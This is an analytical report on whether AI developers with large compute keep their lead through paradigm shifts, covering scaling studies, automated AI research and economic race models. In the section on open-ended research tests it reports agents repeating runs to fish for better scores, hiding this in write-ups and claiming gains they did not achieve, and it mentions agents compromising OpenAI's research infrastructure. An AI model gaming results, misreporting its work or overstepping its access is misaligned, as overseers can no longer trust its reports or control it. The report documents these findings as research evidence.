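N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text. They worked out the loss that the 2020 advice would give at each budget, then how much compute a developer would need to reach the same loss with the best split. Their formula gives these savings:

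| Training compute under the 2020 advice (FLOP) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | None |
| 10^20 | 1.2 times |
| 10^22 | 3.4 times |
| 10^23 | 7.3 times |

A developer training models with 10^19 FLOP would have had no reason to notice the mistake, while one with 10^23 FLOP would have wasted most of its money. The formula gives the cost of following the 2020 advice exactly. Nobody knows how closely most developers followed it, so the formula may overstate what they lost.

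### How much of past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues then combined these results to explain progress up to 2023, using a compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was typical for notable models that year. Because gains multiply, they compared the logarithms of the gains, which add.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, with the 2020 scaling advice | 352 times | 72% |
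| Correction to the scaling advice | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The two changes that depended on scale therefore account for 88% of the total. Forethought thinks the true share may be higher, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, while two other studies it cites found larger gains that grew with compute. Those studies disagree on the size of the gain, with one estimating 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20 times at only 10^20.

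The total depends heavily on extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger than anything tested. If the measured results at 10^16 FLOP stayed fixed but the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860. Forethought's summary of the study, which seems to describe an earlier version, gives 21,400.

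The LSTM might also have done better if researchers had worked as hard on training it as they did on large transformers, which they spent years learning to train. Gundlach and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an older procedure for adjusting parameters looked much worse than its successor until other researchers found suitable settings. Still, the direction of the main result has some outside support. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improved faster with compute than LSTMs at modelling speech.

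Improvements do not always bring larger gains as compute grows. Only one of the architectural changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested clearly did, and some improvements lose value with more compute. According to a paper that Forethought cites, filtering out poor training text helps small models but hurts when the developer has enough compute.

### What 809 released models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied models that developers had already released. They collected scores and training compute for 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test, and the researchers adjusted them for guessing. They then fitted this equation:

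ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The score y is a fraction between 0 and 1, and y/(1 − y) is the odds of a correct answer. The period term covers methods that spread to everyone, and the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce". The remainder covers everything else about a model. According to this equation, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

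Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, and compute, date and developer together did not explain nearly half of it. Compute mattered far more at the frontier. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

| Source of the improvement | Change in the logarithm of the odds |
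|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods that everyone shared | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Other features of the model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Microsoft got about 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. But efficiency varied almost as widely among models from the same company. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Some of this spread comes from specialised models and from tuning for particular tests. Even so, it suggests that a company can't reliably repeat its own best work and that secret techniques are a poor explanation for leadership at the frontier.

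The estimate of compute's contribution may be too high, though. The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 comes from an outside website and implies about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for xAI's later Grok 4. Returns to compute were also lower for bigger models. Ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log odds among the larger half of the major developers' models, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half. If GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4 and the lower return applied, compute would have contributed about 1.3 of the 2.5. This calculation is rough because the other terms would change too, but compute would still be the largest single source.

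A bigger problem for predicting paradigm shifts is that Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. Reasoning was the only paradigm shift in the period they studied. GPT-4.5, their best example of what scale can do, scored slightly below DeepSeek's much cheaper R1 on the Epoch index. When they added ten reasoning models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Their results are good evidence that compute decides who leads among developers using the same method, but much weaker evidence about what happens when only one developer has a new method.

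### Meta's large budget

Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick fell short of DeepSeek's R1, is the clearest recent example of a developer that had plenty of compute and lost ground anyway. Its compute advantage over DeepSeek is smaller than its total spending suggests, because Meta also runs large AI systems that choose what Facebook and Instagram users see. Outside estimates from mid-2025 put these systems' share at about half of Meta's AI compute.

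Meta then tried to recover by spending heavily. It invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered researchers enormous pay. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised the new group "industry-leading levels of compute", and Meta signed contracts to rent more computing capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, but no Meta model had led the Epoch index by June. Anthropic's models led the index in 2026, although Anthropic had about as much compute as Meta's group at the end of 2025, according to estimates with wide margins of error.

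A large cluster seems to protect a developer better against disappearing than against being overtaken. Compute wasn't enough to put Meta in front, but it gave the company another chance after a generation of its models failed. Meta could replace much of its research leadership and train again, while Inflection couldn't continue alone.

### Methods that would make a large cluster worth little

A large cluster would lose much of its value if the next method needed very little compute. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for this possibility in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimated a 75% chance that, after researchers had spent a few years making the method efficient, a single 2023 gaming computer could run a system as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed.

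Byrnes's argument starts from the human brain, which has roughly 10^14 connections between neurons, each carrying on average at most about one signal a second. If copying the effect of one signal takes one arithmetic operation, the brain does up to 10^14 operations a second. A high-end gaming chip can do about 8 × 10^13. Byrnes thinks the real requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers could write the brain's learning method directly instead of imitating each neuron. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is far faster than using the laptop to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator.

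The estimate depends on the brain's method being simple enough for a small team to reproduce. Byrnes thinks it is, but others believe evolution gave the brain many finely tuned mechanisms that programmers will struggle to match. When he wrote, the median forecast for human-level AI on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 operations a second, thousands of times his figure, even though the forecasters were using a less demanding standard. His figure covers only running such a system, although he has since suggested that one gaming chip might be enough to train it too.

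Even if Byrnes is right, a richer developer could run a larger version or many more copies. He considered the objection that bigger systems would still be smarter, and replied that a small developer's system could be dangerous whatever the larger ones could do. That is a sensible answer about safety, but leadership depends on how the developers' systems compare. His stronger point about leadership is that a start-up or university might find the method first and reach human level with the computers it already had, before anyone adapted the method to run across thousands of chips. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes a small team's system going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or months. Rivals might then have too little time to copy it.

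A large cluster would also lose its value if performance stopped improving at a budget newcomers could afford. Whether this happens depends partly on what users want. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that developers with very different budgets eventually converge on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, while a gap can last or grow on a measure without one. They estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of errors. If developer B's model fails 10% of tasks, the model from developer A, which has ten times the compute, fails 7%. If better methods later reduce B's failures to 1%, A's fall to 0.7%. The gap has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 0.3, but A's model still makes 30% fewer errors. A programmer who checks the work every few hours might stop caring about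 the difference, while one who wants an agent to work alone for as long as possible would still pay for A's model.

Compute also matters less when something else limits the pace of research. Suppose each round of experiments takes 10 days of computing and 30 days of testing in a laboratory or on real robots. Ten times the compute shortens the round from 40 days to 31, which makes research only about 1.3 times as fast. A method that learns mainly from physical trials, or from data that only one company can collect, would favour whoever had the laboratory, the robots or the data. Incumbents could still buy these things, but their existing chips wouldn't help much.

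Finally, the new method might need calculations that today's chips do badly. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. For decades, researchers lacked chips that could train neural networks well, until they began using graphics chips, which engineers had designed for video games. Transformers also suit graphics chips, and chip designers have since specialised further. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers.

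Even the usual unit of compute assumes the kind of calculation that current AI uses. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that a chip's H100-equivalent rating normally depends on its peak speed on dense 8-bit operations. "Dense" means that the chip does every multiplication in a block, including those where one number is zero. In the brain, only a few connections are active at any moment. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected to Byrnes's estimate because a chip may run far below its peak speed on such sparse calculations. If the commenter is right, a brain-like method would need more than one gaming chip, but OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would also provide much less usable compute for it than their rating implies.

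Incumbents could recover from a mismatch fairly quickly if suitable chips were already on sale. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so about three-quarters of its computing power at the end of each year had been added that year. It could change most of its fleet within a year or two by ordering different chips. If nobody had yet designed the right chip, the delay could be much longer, and a newcomer that had developed its chip and method together would have a head start of that length.

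## Whether automated research lets the leader find the next paradigm first

A newcomer with a new chip would still have to find the new method, and incumbents may find it first with help from their own models. Frontier developers already give much of their research work to AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, writing and running code as they go. If agents could do a researcher's whole job, a developer could do more research by running more agents on its chips. The developer with the best model would then have an advantage in finding that model's replacement.

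In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink bases a short version of this argument on early access to new models and large budgets for running them. The full version has six steps, any of which could fail.

| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| The leader has the best model for research | A few months' difference in capability matters for research |
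| Its staff use the model before anyone else | Rivals can't buy something nearly as good |
| It runs more copies than its rivals | It can spare the chips, and the copies need little supervision |
| It tests more ideas | Nothing else, such as compute for large experiments, holds research back |
| It finds the next method first | Agents can find new methods as well as refine the current one |
| Its lead grows | Rivals don't copy the method quickly |

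### The leader's share of research effort

Suppose that breakthroughs come at random and that every unit of research effort is equally likely to produce the next one. Each developer's chance of finding it first is then its share of everyone's effort. If the leader works s times as fast as each of n equal rivals, its chance is

P = s / (s + n)

| Leader's research speed | Against one rival | Against four rivals |
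|---|---|---|
| Same as each rival's | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Twice as fast | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Five times as fast | 5/6 | 5/9 |

If the leader has only one rival, increasing its speed advantage from twofold to fivefold raises its chance of finding the next paradigm first by no more than the first doubling did. Even a leader that works twice as fast as anyone else probably won't be first if it has four rivals, which is closer to the actual number of rich developers.

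Rivals use agents too, so s is the ratio of the leader's speed to a rival's. If agents make the leader's research five times as fast and a rival's four times as fast, s is only 1.25 and the leader's chance is 5/9. The large speed-ups developers report therefore matter less than the difference between the best model and the next best.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough way to estimate that difference. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. In early 2025, when Claude models scored about 16 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, studies had not clearly shown any gain. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so 9% may be too high as well.

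The next table applies this rate to several leads. The first row uses scores from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. The second and fourth rows assume the frontier keeps gaining 14 points a year.

*Analysis: a rough conversion that assumes the developers are otherwise equal.*

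| Leader's advantage | Index points | Relative research speed | Chance against one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 1.2 times | 54% |
| A model kept private for three and a half months | 4 | 1.4 times | 59% |
| Best closed models over best open ones, early 2026 | 8 | 2 times | 67% |
| A lead of about 16 months | 19 | 5 times | 83% |

No developer has led the index for as long as 16 months, so a better model alone is unlikely to make a leader five times as fast as a close rival. Running many more copies might.

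Recent models may speed up research more than this conversion suggests. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script that gives a model extra training, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. If all research worked like this, a developer with Fable 5 would have a 64% chance of finding the next paradigm before an otherwise equal rival with Opus 4.6. But the pilot tested a single task with a clear numerical goal, which most research lacks.

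### How developers use their own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the fullest account of automated research from inside a developer. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

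If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's research workforce would in effect have quadrupled, but an agent's workday is worth less because agents still need help. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities. Each researcher was running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's compute had grown too. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures have. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided by November, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

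OpenAI's staff may have had a better model than its customers during part of this period. Agent spending per researcher rose steeply from late July, and the programmer Simon Willison's best guess was that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's staff had such an advantage earlier in the year, when they used Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public got a model of similar strength.

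A developer can also be unable, for a time, to work freely with a very capable model it has made. On 20 July OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted Astra, one of the world's strongest models, to more secure research environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers cut the compute they allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59% and moved most of the freed compute to other models.

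Outsiders can't check most of these figures. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. OpenAI's report is unusually detailed, but it measures how much work the company's agents do, not how many new methods they have found.

### Tests of open-ended AI research

Two groups have tested more directly whether agents can start from an open question and produce a new result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that used SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for the tested models to have seen it. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong baseline, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to invent something better.

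On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the two at similar training times. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it did. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models hid or played down the repeats in their write-ups, so anyone relying on such agents would have to check every result.

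GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and both had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The agents therefore had trouble both coming up with a good idea and implementing one.

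This tested one technique on a small budget. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied 3,000 GPU-hours in well under a minute, and a leader running thousands of agents would try far more ideas. But SDPO improves a single stage of training, so finding it should be much easier than finding the next paradigm.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions from two finished but unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differs from the data a model has learned to expect. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPU credit. The original authors graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

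The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. Their judgement was much worse. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction.

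Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. The agents managed their budgets badly. The Opus agents left more than half of their money unspent, while Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and couldn't use the remaining 100 hours or so, according to R&D World.

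Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. Anthropic asked copies of Claude to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and scored them on how much of the strong model's potential they recovered. The agents recovered 97%, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. But the approach produced no clear gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

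Many of the other tests also use tasks with a clear score. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, some lasting eight days, in which 18 models competed to train a small language model efficiently. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest with an image classifier, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes, while Fable 5 went further. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Agents may soon be able to do what they failed to do in July and October.

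### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Recent mathematical results make it hard to argue that AI can't have original ideas. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had that month posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and had withdrawn three over a sign error. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that one of the company's internal models has also solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

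But mathematical results are unusually easy to check. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, wrote that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate is excellent when a computer or a mathematician can reject a bad proof with little effort. A developer with the same success rate at inventing training methods would run about ten failed experiments for every success, and some of them might need a large cluster.

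An open problem in mathematics also comes with a precise statement of what would count as a solution. Some AI research problems can be stated nearly as precisely, such as "reach this error with a tenth of the compute." An agent that invented the transformer would have seen it beat the best translation systems after a few days of training on eight chips. The first GPT was different because OpenAI's main contribution was to choose a more general goal. Success in mathematics is therefore a good reason to expect that agents will find the next paradigm if it resembles the transformer, but a much weaker reason if it depends on choosing a new goal.

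The limited evidence on transfer is mixed. Astra holds the record on Epoch AI's mathematics index with 170 points, but Fable 5.1 beats it on software engineering, 167 to 164. Astra also failed to match SDPO despite having information about it. However, both tests of open-ended research used released models, while the October mathematics work came from an unreleased OpenAI model, so the leader's best agents may be better researchers than the published results suggest.

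### Research when compute is fixed

Running more agents doesn't give a developer more chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress could keep accelerating if compute and staff stopped growing and only the models improved. In their model this happens when

(g_A / g_R) × r × k > 1

Here g_A and g_R are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, r is the gain in research effort from one more index point, and k is the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate that efficiency and effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the first term is 1, and that k is about 6.5. So r has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% a point. They estimate that r has been 9% in recent years, the figure used earlier.

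Suppose two developers have equal staff and compute, but one starts ahead. Above this threshold, the leader grows faster and pulls away, even if both use the same methods. Below it, the follower grows faster and slowly closes the gap, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. On current estimates developers are still below the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point is rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon, though they have very little data on this.

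Research may be limited more by experiments than by ideas. A method whose gain grows with compute can look weak in a small test, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped ideas because of weak results in small tests. If a developer has 1,000 promising ideas and enough compute to test ten of them at large scale, agents that supply 5,000 ideas don't let it run an eleventh test. The relevant measure of a developer's share of research effort is then its share of large tests, which depends much more on its compute than on how many agents it runs.

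Agents could still help by choosing a better ten. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Deciding what to do next in an ongoing project is probably easier than deciding which strange idea to test on a large cluster, but judgment about what to try matters most here, and it seems to be improving.

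Automation may also favour refining the current method. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and least with new architectures. They predict "growth spurts" that stall once the easy improvements are made. For example, suppose a system has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of compute. If agents cut one part's use to 5 units, the total falls from 100 to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. They could never achieve more than a twofold gain without improving the other part.

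According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Those few decisions may include the ones that lead to a new paradigm.

Automated refinement could help either incumbents or newcomers. It makes existing methods harder to beat, because an untested design has to compete with one that agents have spent months improving. But a neolab with a rough version of a better design could use agents to improve it too. Researchers took years to learn how to train large transformers well, and a newcomer using agents might learn to train its design faster.

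### Renting the leader's models

Rivals can usually buy access to the best model, or to one close to it, for use in their research. Discovery Loop, the start-up that automates experiments, had 43 people running experiments in August. At the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, giving all 43 as much agent time as OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost about $26,000 a day in total. That is less than $10 million a year, and the company has raised $1.2 billion. Matching OpenAI's heaviest users would cost at least ten times as much.

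A leader that rents its models to rivals still pays only what its own agents cost to run, and it can use each new model before release. By the earlier conversion, three and a half months of exclusive use is worth about 1.4 times the research speed, or a 59% chance of finding the next paradigm before one otherwise equal rival. The leader could stop selling its best models, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, and its rivals could fall back on open models. By the same conversion, those rivals would have about half the leader's research speed.

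A neolab can rent the same agents OpenAI uses but still lack the compute to test as many of their ideas. If both have the same agents, the leader's advantage narrows to its larger cluster, which it had before agents existed.

### Keeping the discovery secret

Finding a method first gives a developer little advantage if rivals soon have it too. Rivals caught up with o1 within months, and agents that can do all of a project's engineering should make copying faster. Agents can't fully do this yet, since Fable 5 couldn't match SDPO even when given the paper. A human team working with agents might do much better, and a well-funded rival would have both.

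The leader could keep a new method secret and use it only to speed up its own research. Rivals then wouldn't learn that the method worked, which was the clue that helped them most with GPT-3 and o1, and the leader could extend its lead for as long as the secret held. But it would give up sales, and any researcher who left could take the secret along. Developers also like to show what they can do. When OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, it showed every rival that a model with those abilities was possible before any of them could buy access to it.

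## What race models assume about leads

The earlier formula for who finds the next paradigm first, P = s/(s + n), depends only on how fast each developer is working now, not on how far ahead it was last year. Economists have modelled research races since the late 1970s, and many of their models treat leads differently. A head start of one day can decide the whole race in one model, while in another the gap gradually returns to the same size, however large it was at the start. These assumptions often determine whether a new method can reset AI leadership in a model.

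| Type of model | What a lead is | How it changes | Can the follower pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless patent race | Nothing | – | Either firm can win at any time |
| Race with experience | More past research | Stays the same while both work | No, and it may give up at once |
| Race in several stages | Fewer stages left | By effort or luck | Yes, by finishing a stage first |
| Step-by-step innovation | Number of steps ahead | One step at a time | Only after drawing level |
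| Single draw | A higher draw of capability | Never | Only by taking more risk |
| Copying from the leader | Distance on a capability scale | Moves towards a fixed size | Only if its own research outpaces the leader |
| Hidden progress | Distance on a capability scale | Grows when one firm secretly speeds up | Only if the leader slows down |

### When past research counts for nothing

Around 1980 several economists described patent races in which each firm makes its discovery at a random time. Suppose that z units of research are enough with probability 1 − e^(−z). If a firm has already done y units without success, the chance that z more units will also fail is

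e^(−(y + z)) / e^(−y) = e^(−z)

In this model, a firm's past research doesn't affect its chance of succeeding with further research. One more unit of research gives a 63% chance of success both to a firm that has already done ten units and to a newcomer that has done none. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, objected that no firm in such a model can be ahead, so it isn't really a model of a race. Reinganum's model of incentives has the same property.

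A memoryless race model would suit a search in which failed attempts teach nothing. AI developers, however, learn from failures and keep their existing data centres and trained models. Because the model leaves out these advantages, leadership in it resets at every moment.

### When a small lead makes the follower give up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that experience can reverse the result. Suppose that the longer a firm has worked, the more likely it is to make the discovery in the next month. Suppose also that the prize is large enough for one firm to profit but not two, and that one firm starts a day early.

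If both firms keep working, the early starter is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. It won't quit after that, so the other firm would lose money by continuing and would have to quit. The second firm can foresee this, so it never starts, even though its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

A follower has a reason to compete if it might become the favourite. This can happen when research has two stages, such as working out a concept and then developing it. A follower that is lucky in the first stage can move ahead of a more experienced rival, which may then drop out. The first stage is a little like the search for a new paradigm, except that the loser in a two-stage race can't copy the winner's concept and must find its own.

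A delay in seeing what rivals are doing also gives the follower a chance. In a model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm can take one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away. If the follower knew the leader would take one step, it would take two and tie, which wins the prize half the time. If it knew the leader would take two, it would give up, and the leader would have paid for a second step it didn't need.

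Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable. With these numbers, the leader takes the cheap single step 60% of the time and the follower gives up 60% of the time. The follower wins 12% of races (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5), just enough on average to cover the cost of its attempts. A follower two or more steps behind always gives up. If the firms see each other's progress sooner, an even smaller lead makes the follower quit.

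Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In their model, two firms take turns to move towards a finishing line, and one gives up once the other is far enough ahead. But a firm that is further from the finish can still make its rival quit if it values the prize much more. Vickers also describes a race in which one firm has an advantage because it cares only about stopping the other from winning. An AI incumbent protecting an existing business might be in that position.

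Adding chance makes the result less extreme. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. The follower can still win, but the leader tends to extend its lead because it works harder.

These results depend on a single prize that only the winner receives, which describes AI poorly. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic could all sell reasoning models after OpenAI had released one, so being second was no reason to quit. AI companies also compete over one method after another. Vickers found that in a series of races, intense competition for customers can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can lead firms to take turns in the lead. The same inventions could therefore entrench a leader in one market and reset leadership in another.

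### Fixed steps and single draws

Models of step-by-step innovation rule out leapfrogging by assuming that a follower must catch up with the leader before it can overtake. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that Philippe Aghion and colleagues built this kind of innovation into a model of economic growth in 2001. The assumption fits DeepSeek fairly well, since DeepSeek needed a strong base model before it could make R1, but it fits AMI Labs badly, because Yann LeCun's company is trying to avoid the steps that language-model developers took.

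*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an influential model of an AI race. In the model, each developer draws its capability at random, once, and then decides how much safety to give up for speed. A developer with a poor draw can still win by taking more risk, but no later discovery can change anyone's position.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into a fixed number of steps, but developers still gain speed by ignoring safety. In its main example, a reckless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, so it finishes a 100-step race in about 67 rounds. The careful developer falls further behind in every round because it can't copy anything. Both models are useful for studying why developers might neglect safety, but neither can show how a new method affects a lead.

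### A follower that copies the leader

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, included copying in a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, needed to know how quickly the country behind could catch up if it broke the agreement. He assumed that

follower's progress per month = its own research + δ × capability gap

The second term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute and capability grow.

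The equation is easier to understand if the speeds are constant. Let the leader advance by u points a month, and let the follower's own research add r points a month. The gap, G, then changes each month by

dG/dt = u − r − δG

The leader's progress widens the gap by u, the follower's research narrows it by r, and copying narrows it by δG. When the gap is wide, there is a lot to copy and the gap shrinks. When it is narrow, there is little to copy and the gap grows, provided that u is larger than r. Setting the change to zero gives the size at which the gap settles:

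G* = (u − r)/δ

If the gap starts at G₀, after t months it is G* + (G₀ − G*) · e^(−δt), so the effect of the initial gap gradually disappears.

Suppose the leader gains 1 point a month, the follower's own research adds 0.2 points a month, and copying closes two-fifteenths of the gap each month. The gap settles at 6 points (0.8 ÷ 2/15), or six months of the leader's progress. A gap that started at 3 points would be 5.4 after a year, and one that started at 12 would be 7.2. A lasting change in the gap requires a lasting change in at least one of these three rates.

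| Change to the example | Gap in the long run | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 points | 6 months |
| Leader's speed doubles | 13.5 points | 6.75 months |
| Leader's speed and follower's own research both double | 12 points | 6 months |
| Copying becomes half as fast | 12 points | 12 months |

*Analysis: calculated from the constant-speed equation.*

Doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the capability gap but adds less than a month to its lead. The lead in time is (1 − r/u)/δ, which can't exceed 1/δ, or 7.5 months here, however fast the leader goes. In this equation, a paradigm shift can never give an incumbent a long lead, but only because the rate of copying is fixed. A two-year lead would require copying to close less than about 4% of the gap each month.

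### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

In the same example, the follower is 6 points behind and gains 1 point a month, of which 0.8 comes from copying. If the leader stopped and the follower kept up that speed, it would draw level in six months. But as the gap closes, the follower has less to copy. At 3 points behind it gains only 0.6 a month, and near the end it gains little more than the 0.2 from its own research. The time it needs is

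T = ln(1 + δG₀/r)/δ

which comes to about 12 months. The first 3 points take 3.8 months and the last 3 take 8.2.

Gan also used a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up over time, to test ways of holding the follower back. Even a very successful crackdown that halved the rate of copying would give a halted leader only about three more months, raising the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would raise it to 13.5 months.

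The follower also needs less time to catch up if both countries pause while it keeps adding chips. After a two-year pause, a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up in 5.7 months, even though the capability gap would be the same as at the start.

### Where the 81% comes from

Gan reports that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. His capability scale runs from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that is better than human scientists in every field. The follower starts 0.0585 behind the leader, and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, which at first adds about 0.0062 a month. The follower's own research adds about 0.0014. The 81% share is calculated from unrounded numbers.

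The arithmetic is correct, but Gan says that the 81% is implied by the model, not measured, so it isn't evidence of how much real developers copy. He chose the follower's research speed and the rate of diffusion to reproduce a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, which are both judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share is also sensitive to the inputs. With constant speeds and a twelve-month catch-up time, it would be 94% for a four-month lag, 80% for six months and 58% for eight.

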